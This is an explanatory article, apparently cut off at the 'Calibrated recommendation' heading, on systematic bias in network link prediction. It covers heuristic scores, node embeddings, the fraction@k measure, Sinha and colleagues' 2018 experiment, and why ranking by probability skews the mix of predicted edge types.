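# Systematic bias in link prediction: how prediction methods favour some kinds of new edges over others

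## Networks, link prediction and what bias means here

Link prediction estimates which pairs of nodes with no recorded connection in a network are actually connected or will connect later. Social platforms use it to suggest contacts, online shops to suggest products, and biologists to decide which protein interactions to test. A prediction method scores these pairs and ranks them from most to least likely. The top-ranked pairs often differ in kind from the connections that turn up. They may be too close together in the network, include too many of its best-connected nodes or, in social networks, fall too often within a single group. Sinha, Cazabet and Vaudaine (2018) named this tendency systematic bias in *Systematic Biases in Link Prediction*.

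### The vocabulary of networks

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. In a power grid, the nodes are generators and substations, and the edges are transmission lines.

The neighbours of a node x are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of x, written k(x), is the number of its neighbours. Degrees can vary widely within one network. Zhou, Lü and Zhang (2009), in *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information*, used a network of 332 US airports in which the average airport had about 13 direct connections, while more than 40% had three or fewer. A node of very high degree is called a hub. There is no agreed threshold, but Sinha and colleagues define hubs as the 10% of nodes with the highest degrees.

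The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Two people who are not friends but have a friend in common are at distance two. If they later become friends, the new edge completes a triangle. Sociologists call the tendency of networks to form such triangles triadic closure.

A community is a set of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the network, such as a school class or a research field. Communities can be found from the edges alone, whereas homophily, the tendency of nodes with the same attribute to be neighbours, also depends on what the nodes are like. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews the evidence for homophily in human relationships, where race and ethnicity create the sharpest divides in the United States, and separates it into two components. Baseline homophily is the level that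 group sizes alone would produce. If 80% of the pupils in a school belong to one group and 20% to another, friendships formed at random would join pupils of the same group about 68% of the time. Inbreeding homophily is whatever exceeds that baseline. In one study the paper describes, third-graders had two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, and by middle school the figure had dropped to 10%. A high share of same-group edges, whether observed or predicted, is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with.

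### Hidden edges and future edges

A network with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the pairs that don't already have an edge are the candidate pairs. A predictor scores the candidates using the observed edges, and some methods also use node attributes. It then sorts the candidates by score. To judge the ranking, a researcher needs some real edges that were not given to the predictor.

One way to test a link prediction method is to hide some of a network's known edges. Zhou and colleagues removed a random 10% of the edges, gave each method the remaining 90%, and checked how highly it scored the hidden ones. This imitates a network with missing edges, which is common in biology. Lü and Zhou (2010), in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks*, reported that 80% of molecular interactions in yeast cells and 99.7% of those in human cells were still unknown. Confirming an interaction takes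 expensive laboratory work, so ranking the likely ones well saves money.

A method can also be tested on edges that form later. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, built co-authorship networks from five sections of a physics preprint archive for 1994 to 1996. They tried to predict which authors who had not yet written a paper together would do so in 1997 to 1999, counting only people who published at least three papers in each period. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time. Ranking pairs by the number of co-authors they shared did 18 to 47 times better, but the highest accuracy in the study was only about 16%.

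Researchers have often treated the two versions as one problem. Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, point out that the usual test ignores the dates of edges and deletes some at random, although a randomly deleted edge may not look like a future one. The two kinds of edge can differ greatly in the distance between their endpoints. Between 71% and 83% of the new collaborations in Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's data joined authors at distance three or more. In the two networks where Sinha and colleagues hid random edges, most of the hidden edges joined nodes that were otherwise at distance two. This is probably partly because a paper with five authors creates edges between all ten pairs of them. If one of these edges is deleted, its endpoints still have three neighbours in common, whereas authors who have not yet written together may have none.

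Studies of link prediction often use three measures of accuracy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen real edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counting half. Precision@k is the share of the k highest-ranked candidate pairs that are real edges. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision values at each rank where a real edge appears.

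Lü and Zhou give a small example. Two hidden edges score 0.5 and 0.6, and three non-edges score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Of the six possible comparisons, the hidden edge scores higher in three and ties in two, so AUROC is (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. The two highest scores, both 0.6, belong to one hidden edge and one non-edge, so precision@2 is 0.5. AUROC stays the same however rare real edges are, so it overstates performance in networks where almost every candidate pair is a non-edge.

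### Six simple scores

The oldest predictors are formulas that someone wrote down because they seemed sensible, and the literature calls them heuristics. Write Γ(x) for the set of neighbours of x. The common neighbours score simply counts the overlap:

common neighbours: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|

Counting common neighbours relies on triadic closure, the idea that people with many colleagues in common are likely to meet. But the raw count favours people with many colleagues, so the Jaccard coefficient divides it by the number of distinct neighbours that nodes x and y have between them. The result is the probability that a node picked at random from all the neighbours of x or y is a neighbour of both.

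Jaccard: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / |Γ(x) ∪ Γ(y)|

Two further scores give a shared neighbour z less weight the higher its degree, k(z). Having the same obscure friend is much stronger evidence that two people know each other than knowing the same celebrity. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised their index to judge whether two personal home pages were related, giving more weight to rarer shared features. In a network, the shared features are shared neighbours. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar formula by imagining that x sends a resource to y through their shared neighbours. Each shared neighbour holds one unit and splits it equally among all its own neighbours, so y receives 1/k(z) from each.

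Adamic-Adar: the sum of 1/log k(z) over all z in Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)

resource allocation: the sum of 1/k(z) over the same z

The two scores differ little when degrees are low, but resource allocation discounts much more heavily when they are high. Among ten simple scores, it ranked first or tied for first on all six of Zhou and colleagues' networks, though usually by very little. Its clearest lead was on the airport network, where its AUROC was 0.955, against 0.937 for common neighbours.

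Why one over the degree should be the right discount was long a matter of trial and error. Shi and Meyer (2026), in *Why Weighting Matters*, derive it from a model in which every node has a position in a curved (hyperbolic) space. Nodes near the centre are popular, nodes in similar directions are alike, and any two nodes within a fixed distance of each other have an edge. Shared neighbours are then evidence about how far apart x and y are in this hidden space, and high-degree ones are poorer evidence. The weights that estimate the angle between x and y with the least variance approach a multiple of 1/k(z) as the degree grows, which is resource allocation. For a pair about whose shared neighbours one has no information, the crude estimate that remains depends on the product of the two degrees. That product is itself an old predictor:

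preferential attachment: k(x) · k(y)

The preferential attachment score comes from a model of network growth in which nodes attract new edges in proportion to the edges they already have. It does not depend on how close the two nodes being scored are in the network.

The score that Leo Katz proposed in 1953 counts all the routes between two nodes and discounts the long ones. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair with an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The entry for x and y in the matrix power Aˡ is the number of routes of length l between them, including routes that revisit nodes. With a damping factor β between 0 and 1,

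Katz: β(A)ₓᵧ + β²(A²)ₓᵧ + β³(A³)ₓᵧ + …

For small enough β the sum is finite, and the scores of all pairs form the matrix (I − βA)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. When β is very small, the ranking is almost the same as that of common neighbours, because routes of length two contribute most of the score for unconnected pairs. Unlike the four overlap scores, Katz gives a positive score to any pair with a path between them.

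### Fourteen pairs on a small graph

The example network has seven nodes, H and A to F, with the edges H–A, H–B, H–C, H–D, A–B, D–E and E–F. H is the hub, with degree 4. A, B, D and E have degree 2, and C and F have degree 1. Of the 21 possible pairs, 7 have an edge, which leaves 14 candidate pairs. The table groups pairs with identical values, and the Adamic-Adar column uses natural logarithms.

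| Candidate pairs | Distance | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Adamic-Adar | Resource allocation | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H–E | 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 1.44 | 1/2 | 8 |
| D–F | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.44 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A–D, B–D | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 1/4 | 4 |
| A–C, B–C, C–D | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 1/4 | 2 |
| H–F | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A–E, B–E | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C–E | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
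| A–F, B–F | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C–F | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Common neighbours splits the list in half. The seven pairs at distance two each have one common neighbour and the seven pairs farther apart have none, so the method ranks every pair at distance two above the rest but leaves the pairs within each half tied. Real networks have the same kind of ties on a larger scale. In a map of 5,022 internet routers, Zhou and colleagues found that 99.59% of the node pairs had no common neighbour, and 91% of the remaining pairs had exactly one.

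Jaccard, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation keep this division but reorder the seven pairs in the upper half. Jaccard's top four pairs all include C or F, which have a single edge each, because a short list of neighbours makes the denominator small. H–E, which includes the hub, comes last of the seven. Adamic-Adar and resource allocation put H–E and D–F first because the common neighbours of these pairs, D and E respectively, have degree 2, whereas the other five pairs meet through H.

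Preferential attachment ranks H–E first with a score of 8. The other hub pair, H–F, ties for second with four other pairs. Three of these five pairs, including H–F, are three steps apart. The score depends only on degree, so distance does not affect it.

The graph also divides naturally into two communities, {H, A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, joined only by the edge H–D. Three of the fourteen candidate pairs (A–C, B–C and D–F) lie inside a community, and all three are among Jaccard's top four. Nodes in the same community tend to have neighbours in common, so a score that rewards shared neighbours also favours pairs within a community, even though none of the formulas here uses community membership.

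Whether such a leaning makes predictions less accurate depends on the network. Preferential attachment reached an AUROC of 0.907 on a network of US political blogs, where highly connected nodes do link to each other. It scored 0.446 on a power grid and 0.464 on the router network, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The hubs in those two networks are local centres that are far apart, and long cables are rare, so the hubs seldom link to each other.

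### Learned vectors

Later methods learn a vector for each node, called an embedding, and score a pair by comparing its two vectors. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) gets the vectors from random walks. It starts several walks at every node, and each walk moves to a randomly picked neighbour for a fixed number of steps. It then treats walks as sentences and nodes as words, and uses a technique from language modelling to adjust each node's vector until it predicts which nodes occur within a few steps of that node. Nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, and one stated aim was for the distance between vectors to reflect community membership. On the seven-node graph, with a window of two steps, F and D often occur together, while F and H never do. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, added settings that make the walks stay near their start or range farther.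 They call these walks "biased", which refers only to the unequal chances of each step. To score a pair, one usually multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and either adds up the products or passes them to a classifier.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) starts with a list of features for each node and builds its vectors by passing information along edges. In every layer, each node's new vector is a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplied by a matrix of learned weights and put through a simple non-linear function. The contribution of y to x has weight 1/√((k(x) + 1)(k(y) + 1)), so degree affects the vectors even before training. On the seven-node graph, the weights going into H add up to 1.29 and those going into C to 0.82. Two layers carry information over two edges. A pair's score is commonly the dot product of its two vectors, mapped to the range from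 0 to 1, but a small neural network can also compute it. Training raises the scores of observed edges and lowers those of negative samples, which are unconnected pairs drawn as counter-examples.

*A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls graph neural networks (the family that includes GCNs) the leading approach to the task. Researchers still use the simple scores for comparison. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026), for instance, includes an experiment that trains models to reproduce common neighbours, Adamic-Adar, resource allocation and Katz scores.

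### Systematic bias and two other biases

Sinha and colleagues define systematic bias as "a tendency to predict some types of links more than others". Taken alone, this would make nearly every predictor biased, since real networks also produce some types of edge more than others. The comparison they make supplies the missing standard. Choose an edge type, meaning a class of pairs with some property, such as being at distance two, including a hub, or lying inside one community. Find the share of that type among the k highest-ranked candidate pairs, which they call fraction@k. Then compare it with the reference mix, the share of each type among the edges that really appear. The bias toward a type T amounts to

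fraction@k of T − share of T among the real new edges

A positive value means that the predictor over-produces the type, and a negative value means that it under-produces it.

Suppose the edges C–D and A–E appear in the seven-node graph. One joins nodes at distance two and the other joins nodes at distance three, so the reference share of distance two is one half. The top seven pairs under common neighbours are all at distance two, which gives a fraction@7 of 1 and a bias of 0.5. One of the seven predictions is correct, but this does not affect the bias. The bias depends on the choice of reference. Using the share of distance two among all candidate pairs would give the same result here, because that share is also one half. In a large sparse network it is tiny, and measured against it even a perfect predictor would look heavily biased toward nearby nodes.

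Systematic bias differs from the more familiar problem of unequal accuracy, where a method works better for some nodes than for others. Lü and Zhou describe an index that divides the number of common neighbours by the product of the two degrees. It was the second worst of ten overall, yet very good at finding missing edges between two nodes of low degree. That result concerns how well the index tells real edges from non-edges within one type of pair, whereas systematic bias concerns how many pairs of each type rank at the top. A method can have unequal accuracy without systematic bias, or the reverse. Suppose a predictor separates edges from non-edges perfectly both among pairs with a hub and among pairs without one, but adds a large bonus to the score of every hub pair. It is equally accurate within both types, but its top predictions fill up with hub pairs, including many that are not edges.

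Bias in the test data differs from bias in a method, because it changes the method's test result but not how the method ranks any given pairs. Kalyani and colleagues note that testers usually draw non-edges at random from the whole network. Most random pairs in a large network are far apart, while real edges tend to join nodes that were already close, so a method can do well on such a test mainly by measuring distance. Comparisons between methods can mislead for a related reason, because overlap scores apply only to pairs at distance two, while other methods apply to any pair. The degree bias in the title of *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) is likewise a property of the task used for testing. A skewed test can also distort a measurement of systematic bias, because fraction@k depends on which candidate pairs are in the sample.

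## Measuring which edges a predictor over-produces

A single value of fraction@k describes the mix of edge types at one point in a ranking. Sinha and colleagues plotted it at every k and found that several methods over-produced an edge type among their first predictions but under-produced it by the thousandth prediction.

### Drawing the curve

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the edges into a learning set, which the predictor uses, and a hidden prediction set, which holds either the latest edges or a random selection.
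2. Score the candidate pairs using the learning set and sort them by score.
3. Choose an edge type and mark every candidate pair that belongs to it. Distances come from the learning set, since any new edge puts its endpoints at distance one.
4. Compute fraction@k for each k.
5. Compute the share of the type in the prediction set and draw it as a horizontal line for comparison.

A perfect predictor would rank every real edge above every non-edge. Suppose there are 1,000 real edges and 55% of them include a hub. If the predictor orders the real edges at random, its curve stays close to 0.55 until k reaches 1,000. After that only non-edges remain, and the curve moves towards the share of hub pairs among all candidates. With M real edges, a share r of the type among them and a share s among the non-edges,

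fraction@k = (M·r + (k − M)·s) / k, for k > M

Hubs are 10% of the nodes, so a random pair includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The perfect curve therefore drops to 0.37 at k = 2,000 and 0.23 at k = 10,000. This drop is not a bias, so the horizontal line is a fair comparison only up to k = M.

The left end of the curve also needs care because it is based on few pairs. This perfect predictor would typically miss the true share by about 0.16 in either direction at k = 10, and by about 0.05 at k = 100. Sinha and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported averages, which helps reduce this noise.

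Large networks have too many candidate pairs to score them all, so researchers usually score a sample. For this measurement, the sample has to keep the natural proportion of non-edges. If the same 1,000 real edges were combined with only 1,000 non-edges, the sample would contain 550 + 190 = 740 hub pairs, and a predictor that ranked every hub pair first would have a fraction@1,000 of 0.74. The same predictor would reach 1 with several hundred thousand non-edges in the sample, so the balanced sample hides most of its bias.

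In data on messages or meetings, a pair that already has an edge can connect again. *Evaluating Link Prediction Accuracy on Dynamic Networks with Added and Removed Edges* (2016) reports that an edge was over 30 times as likely between two nodes that had already connected as between two nodes at distance two, and over 300 times as likely as between two nodes at distance three or more. If the candidate set includes pairs that have already connected, repeated contacts can dominate both the predictions and the reference mix.

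### The 2018 experiment

Sinha and colleagues used two static networks, Facebook and AstroPh (co-authorship in astrophysics), and one with dated edges, from the Russian social network VK. *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction* (Mara, Lijffijt and de Bie, 2020), which also uses the two static networks, lists Facebook with 4,039 nodes and 88,234 edges, and AstroPh with 18,772 nodes and an average degree of 22. Sinha and colleagues put 80% of each network's edges in the learning set. They chose the other 20% at random in the static networks and took the latest edges in VK. They dropped everything outside the largest connected component of the learning set.

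Sinha and colleagues compared five methods. The first, which they call "heuristics", is a supervised logistic classifier that learns weights for all the overlap scores, the preferential attachment score and the two nodes' degrees. The other four learn a vector of 128 numbers for each node. Laplacian Eigenmaps takes its vectors from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network's edges, which places neighbours near one another. HOPE builds its vectors by compressing a table of node similarities that takes longer paths into account. node2vec learns from random walks. VERSE trains a small neural network to make the similarities between vectors match the similarities between nodes in the network.

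For the embeddings, the researchers gave a classifier the entry-by-entry product of the vectors of the two nodes in a pair. They trained each classifier on a quarter of the learning set's edges and an equal number of non-edges, then used its score to rank unseen pairs. The test sample kept the natural proportion of non-edges. The accuracy results follow, with dashes where Sinha and colleagues give no value.

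| Measure | Network | Heuristics | Laplacian Eigenmaps | HOPE | node2vec | VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Facebook | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| AP | AstroPh | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AP | VK | 0.063 | – | – | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| AUROC | Facebook | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| AUROC | AstroPh | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| AUROC | VK | 0.87 | – | – | 0.77 | 0.89 |

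The heuristics had the highest average precision (AP) on all three networks, and on VK they scored three times as high as VERSE. By AUROC, VERSE tied with them on Facebook and was slightly ahead on AstroPh and VK. The AP values are modest, but random guessing would score only about 0.002 on Facebook and 0.0002 on AstroPh, the shares of real edges among the candidates. VK was clearly the hardest of the three networks and the only one where the task was to predict future edges.

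Later work by Mara and colleagues supports the ranking by accuracy. They tested 17 embedding methods on seven networks and found that simple heuristics beat many of them. Their scores are not comparable with the AP values above because their test used equal numbers of edges and non-edges.

To measure systematic bias, Sinha and colleagues sampled random unconnected pairs of nodes until the sample contained 1,000 real edges. Given the sizes of the networks, that takes about 460,000 pairs on Facebook and more than four million on AstroPh. They then plotted fraction@k curves for three edge types.

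Most real edges in Facebook and AstroPh joined nodes at distance two, but the share was much lower in VK. The heuristics strongly over-produced such pairs. Most embeddings also over-produced them among their first predictions, but their share of such pairs then fell, often below the true share by k = 1,000.

Between 50% and 60% of the real edges included at least one hub. The heuristics predicted too many of these edges, and Laplacian Eigenmaps predicted too few. The remaining methods had no clear tendency, and VERSE came closest to the true share at k = 1,000 on all three networks.

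The researchers found communities with the Louvain algorithm, a widely used method that looks for groups with many more internal edges than chance would produce. The true share of edges inside a community varied widely between the networks. The heuristics over-produced these edges on every network, and so did most of the embeddings, especially among the first few predictions. The exceptions were node2vec on Facebook and Laplacian Eigenmaps on AstroPh.

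Sinha and colleagues conclude that the heuristics reduce diversity because they favour either the most similar nodes or the most popular ones, and that embeddings, particularly VERSE, may help. The case for VERSE is strongest for hubs. It was less biased than the heuristics, but it was still among the methods that over-produced edges within communities.

### How the most accurate method can be the most biased

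It may seem odd that the method with the best average precision had the worst mix. A little algebra shows how the two fit together. Set k equal to M, the number of real edges, and let p be precision@M. The predictor then makes (1 − p)M wrong predictions and misses exactly as many real edges. Its correct predictions count equally in its own mix and in the true one, so they cancel. If b is the share of the edge type among the wrong predictions and c its share among the missed edges,

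fraction@M − true share = (1 − p)(b − c)

The bias at this point comes entirely from the difference between the edges the predictor wrongly included and those it missed. It can't be larger than the error rate 1 − p.

In the seven-node graph, with communities {H, A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, suppose four edges appear: A–C, C–D, D–F and A–E. Two of them, A–C and D–F, lie inside a community, so the true share of internal edges is 50%. Jaccard's top four predictions are A–C, B–C, C–D and D–F. Three of these are correct, and three are internal. The wrong prediction, B–C, is internal and the missed edge, A–E, is not, so the bias is 0.25 × (1 − 0), or 25 percentage points, the largest possible at 75% precision.

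The heuristics' average precision of 0.74 on Facebook and 0.79 on AstroPh suggests that roughly three quarters of their first 1,000 predictions were right, though average precision doesn't measure this directly. If so, their bias at k = 1,000 could not have been much above 25 points on either network. On VK, where average precision was 0.063, most predictions were wrong and there was almost no such limit. Better accuracy would shrink the bias on all three networks, but only a perfect predictor is guaranteed to get the mix of edge types right at k = M. Even a model that gives every pair its exact probability can distort the mix, because its top predictions come from whichever types are easiest to predict.

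### Hidden edges and future edges have different mixes

In two of the three networks, the reference mix came from edges that the researchers had hidden at random. Results from Kalyani and colleagues can be used to check how well such edges substitute for edges that form later. For nine networks with dates, they computed the share of edges joining nodes at distance two, both among new edges in the last 25% of the interactions and among a random 10% of the edges. In three of the nine, almost all edges joined nodes at distance two either way. The shares for the other six were as follows.

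| Network | Future edges at distance two | Randomly hidden edges at distance two |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics co-authors | 84% | 99.6% |
| Maths question site | 78% | 88% |
| Student messages | 50% | 66% |
| Online forum | 44% | 59% |
| Email in a research organisation | 95% | 97% |
| Connections between internet operators | 82% | 76% |

On the co-author network, a predictor that returns only pairs at distance two would over-produce them by 0.4 points relative to the hidden edges and by 16 points relative to the future edges. Measured against the hidden edges alone, it would appear unbiased.

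Part of the gap comes from the amount of data removed. If an edge's endpoints have a single common neighbour, they keep it with probability 0.81 when a random 10% of the edges are removed, but 0.56 when 25% are. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because co-authors tend to have several common neighbours, and the difference is reversed in the network of internet operators.

Fei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity*, found a related difference by looking at the order in which edges appear. They asked how many cycles (closed loops) a network would contain at each stage of its growth if its edges had arrived in random order. A cycle of length l exists once all l of its edges do, so after m of M edges the expected number is the final number times

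C(m, l) / C(M, l)

where C(m, l) is the number of ways to choose l edges out of m. When m is 80% of M, this ratio is about 0.8 to the power l, or 0.41 for cycles of four edges and 0.26 for cycles of six. In all seven datasets where they made the comparison, the real network had more of both than the random order predicts, at every intermediate stage they measured.

The first 80% of a growing network's edges contain more of its final four-edge cycles than the 41% expected if the other edges were removed at random, so the last 20% complete fewer. Hidden edges tend to be more deeply embedded in their surroundings than new edges, which agrees with five of the six rows above. A test on hidden edges will therefore usually understate how strongly a predictor favours nearby nodes.

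It also affects how to read the 2018 result on distance. Kalyani and colleagues hid 10% of the edges of a Facebook network of the same size, and 99.8% of the hidden edges joined nodes at distance two. That share would be a little lower with 20% hidden, but when nearly all real edges are of one type, a predictor can't over-produce that type by much. The evidence that heuristics strongly over-produce distance-two pairs must therefore come mainly from VK.

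Testing on hidden edges rather than future ones also changes how methods compare. Kalyani and colleagues ranked 58 methods by accuracy under both set-ups, separately for pairs at distance two and distance three. The two rankings were only weakly correlated on seven of the nine networks, and in a few cases the correlation was negative. So the order of the methods on Facebook and AstroPh may not hold for friendships or collaborations that formed later.

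### Other reference mixes

Future edges are the natural reference for forecasting how a network will grow. Studies have used several other references, and the same ranking can look biased in opposite directions depending on the reference. In the seven-node example, three of Jaccard's top four pairs lie inside a community.

| Reference mix | Share inside a community | Apparent bias of Jaccard's top four |
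|---|---|---|
| The 4 new edges | 50% | +25 points |
| The 7 existing edges | 86% | −11 points |
| All 14 candidate pairs | 21% | +54 points |

Jaccard over-produces internal edges compared with the edges that appear next, but under-produces them compared with the current network. The measured bias also depends on the cut-off, k. Among Jaccard's top seven pairs, the internal share falls to 43%, which is still about 10 points above the 33% expected from a perfect predictor at that cut-off. Comparing it with the fixed 50% line would give a misleading bias of −7 points, because k is now larger than the number of real edges.

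Sanz-Cruzado and Castells, in *Beyond Accuracy in Link Prediction*, used existing edges as their reference. Their data were interactions between 9,528 Twitter users over one month in 2015. They ran 15 prediction methods on roughly the first three weeks, added each method's top ten suggestions per user to the network, and recorded how its structure changed. One measure, which rises as more edges run between communities, was 0.146 before they added any suggestions. It stayed at 0.146 with common neighbours and rose only to 0.149 with Adamic-Adar. Suggesting the most popular users to everyone raised it to 0.295.

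By this standard the overlap scores hardly favour internal edges, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that a combination of similar scores over-produced them on every network. The datasets differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the choice of reference probably explains much of the difference. Louvain chooses communities so that existing edges fall inside them. Real new edges played no part in that choice, so they are likely to cross between communities more often. A predictor that reproduces the existing mix of internal and cross-community edges would then over-produce internal edges compared with the real new edges.

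For hubs, the comparison with existing edges gives a result closer to the 2018 one. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells measured how evenly incoming edges were spread over users, where 1 means that everyone has the same number. The original network scored 0.161. The most accurate method, which suggests contacts based on users with similar connections, lowered this to 0.119, and only four methods other than random guessing raised it. Jaccard, one of the four, raised it to 0.217 and was among the least accurate methods, with 1.7% of its suggestions correct against 6.8% for the best method.

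The mix of types among all candidate pairs is a poor reference for measuring systematic bias, but it is a useful baseline for how much structure a predictor adds. The curve for a perfect predictor ends at this mix.

On a platform that already recommends contacts, some future edges exist only because of the recommendations. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) used Tumblr data to separate recommended links from those that users made on their own, and found that the recommended links went to more popular accounts. If the prediction set contains both kinds, a new predictor that also favours popular accounts will look less biased than it is. Spontaneous links would be a cleaner reference, but usually only the platform can identify them.

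Whether a recommender leans towards popular accounts can depend on what we take as normal behaviour without it. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) describes an audit of Twitter's friend recommendations in which some test accounts followed the recommender's suggestions and others followed people through social endorsement. The accounts that used the recommender followed users who were more popular than those the endorsement accounts followed, but about as popular as those a comparison group of Twitter users followed.

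A high share of one edge type is sometimes the goal. *Link-Prediction Enhanced Consensus Clustering for Complex Networks* (2015) uses link prediction to fill in missing edges so that a network's communities become easier to detect. It measures the share of top-ranked pairs that lie inside a community, the same calculation as fraction@k, and treats a high share as success. All the predictors it tested achieved a high share when few edges ran between communities. When communities were more mixed and many edges were missing, a large part of the top-ranked pairs crossed between communities. A method's preference for internal edges therefore depends on the network, and weakens when there is less detectable community structure.

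### How far the 2018 findings carry

Three networks are a small sample for a property that varies from network to network. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) show how strongly it can vary in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*. They modelled artificial networks on a political blog network, Facebook friendships and a co-authorship network, and divided the nodes of each into two groups. For each of the three cases, they generated 1,024 networks by combining 32 values for the relative size of the groups with 32 values for the strength of homophily. On each network they trained node2vec, a GCN and a matrix factorisation method to recommend ten contacts per node, and measured how unequally the methods treated same-group and cross-group pairs.

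A model given only measures of network structure, and no individual predictions, explained at least 99% of the variation in one fairness measure and at least 91% in the other. Homophily alone accounted for most of this. The percentages are high partly because only two settings varied within each case, whereas real networks differ in many more ways. Still, the same method produced very different group biases on different networks, so a ranking of methods based on three networks could easily change on a fourth. VERSE's advantage over the other embeddings is the finding most likely to change, because it rests on small differences between curves. The heuristics' bias towards hubs and internal edges is more credible because it appeared on all three networks, including the one with real future edges.

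Using a single community algorithm is probably a smaller problem. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells tried several on their Twitter data and found that the choice made little difference. But Louvain puts each node in exactly one community, and Sinha and colleagues point out that overlapping communities could change the results, because edges may be especially likely where two communities overlap.

Later studies have extended parts of the 2018 experiment without repeating all of it. Kalyani and colleagues measured the distance mix of real edges on many more networks, but not the mix of the predictions. Fei and colleagues similarly sorted the new edges in growing networks by whether they repeated an old contact or closed a cycle of three, four or six edges. Marey and colleagues measured how fair predictions were between groups on thousands of networks, but did not compare the predictions with the edges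 that appeared next. A 2025 benchmark of 27 models on 95 networks, summarised on the web page *degree bias in link prediction*, found that a model can score very well on the usual test just by predicting edges between high-degree nodes. A fraction@k comparison on the same scale, with dated edges and current graph neural networks, would settle much of what the 2018 experiment left open.

Measuring the bias does not explain where it comes from. Sinha and colleagues could explain it for the heuristics, whose formulas reward shared neighbours and high degree by design. Most embeddings also over-produced internal edges, even though they have no such built-in rules, and in 2018 the researchers knew of no explanation.

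## Why choosing the most probable pairs distorts the mix

Ranking itself causes some of the over-representation of certain edge types. Even a predictor that gives every candidate pair its exact probability can fill the top of its list with a single type.

### Near pairs and far pairs

Suppose a network has 1,000 candidate pairs at distance two, each with a 0.3 probability of becoming an edge, and 200,000 pairs farther apart, each with a probability of 0.001. About 300 near edges and 200 far edges will appear, so the reference mix is 60% near and 40% far. If a predictor estimates all these probabilities correctly and names the 500 most probable pairs, all 500 will be near, because each near pair is 300 times as likely to become an edge as any far pair.

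Replacing some of them with far pairs restores the mix, but each replacement gives up 0.3 expected correct predictions and gains 0.001.

| The 500 chosen pairs | Share of near pairs | Expected correct predictions | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 near | 100% | 150 | 30% |
| 400 near, 100 far | 80% | 120.1 | 24% |
| 300 near, 200 far | 60% | 90.2 | 18% |

Far edges make up 40% of what appears, but they are spread so thinly that 200 guesses find 0.2 of them on average.

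The all-near list has a fraction@500 of 1 for near pairs, a bias of 40 percentage points. The formula for the bias at k = M gives the same figure. About 350 of the 500 predictions (70%) are wrong, all of them near pairs, and the list misses about 350 real edges, of which 150 (43%) are near. The bias is therefore 0.7 × (1 − 0.43), or 0.4, even though every probability is right.

### The probability ranking principle

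Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, has a general rule for this situation. Under the probability ranking principle, a search system serves its user best by listing documents from most to least likely to be relevant. In *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook, van Rijsbergen traces the idea to W. S. Cooper and to a 1964 claim by Maron. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that it holds only under certain assumptions.

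The expected precision@k of a list is the sum of its pairs' probabilities divided by k, even if the edges influence one another. Replacing a pair with a more probable one from outside the list raises this value, so the k most probable pairs have the highest expected precision@k. Changing that list to improve its mix can't raise expected precision, and leaves it the same only if some pairs tie.

García-Pérez, Aliakbarisani and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability of missing links in complex networks*, proved the equivalent result for hidden edges. In their model each pair has its own probability p of being an edge, and a researcher hides a random share q of the edges. A pair with no visible edge then has a hidden one with probability

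qp / (1 − p + qp)

This rises with p, so ordering the pairs by p is still the best strategy. Its precision is limited, though, because which edges form depends partly on chance. Better methods can't remove the errors that come from chance, and the bias in the mix at k = M can be as large as the error rate, so some bias would still be possible with better methods.

*When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) gives three conditions for the principle to be optimal. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. The probabilities must also be certain, and the user must judge each document independently of the others.

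The last condition often fails in practice. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) gives the example of a search for "Trojan horse", which may refer to malware or to the Greek legend. Ranking by probability can fill the page with the more likely meaning and give nothing to people who wanted the other one. If the aim is for each user to find at least one good result, a mixed list does better. Link prediction involves the same choice. A laboratory that will test all 500 predicted pairs wants as many hits as possible, but a person who will add one contact from a list of ten may gain little if all ten belong to the same circle.

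### Calibrated recommendation

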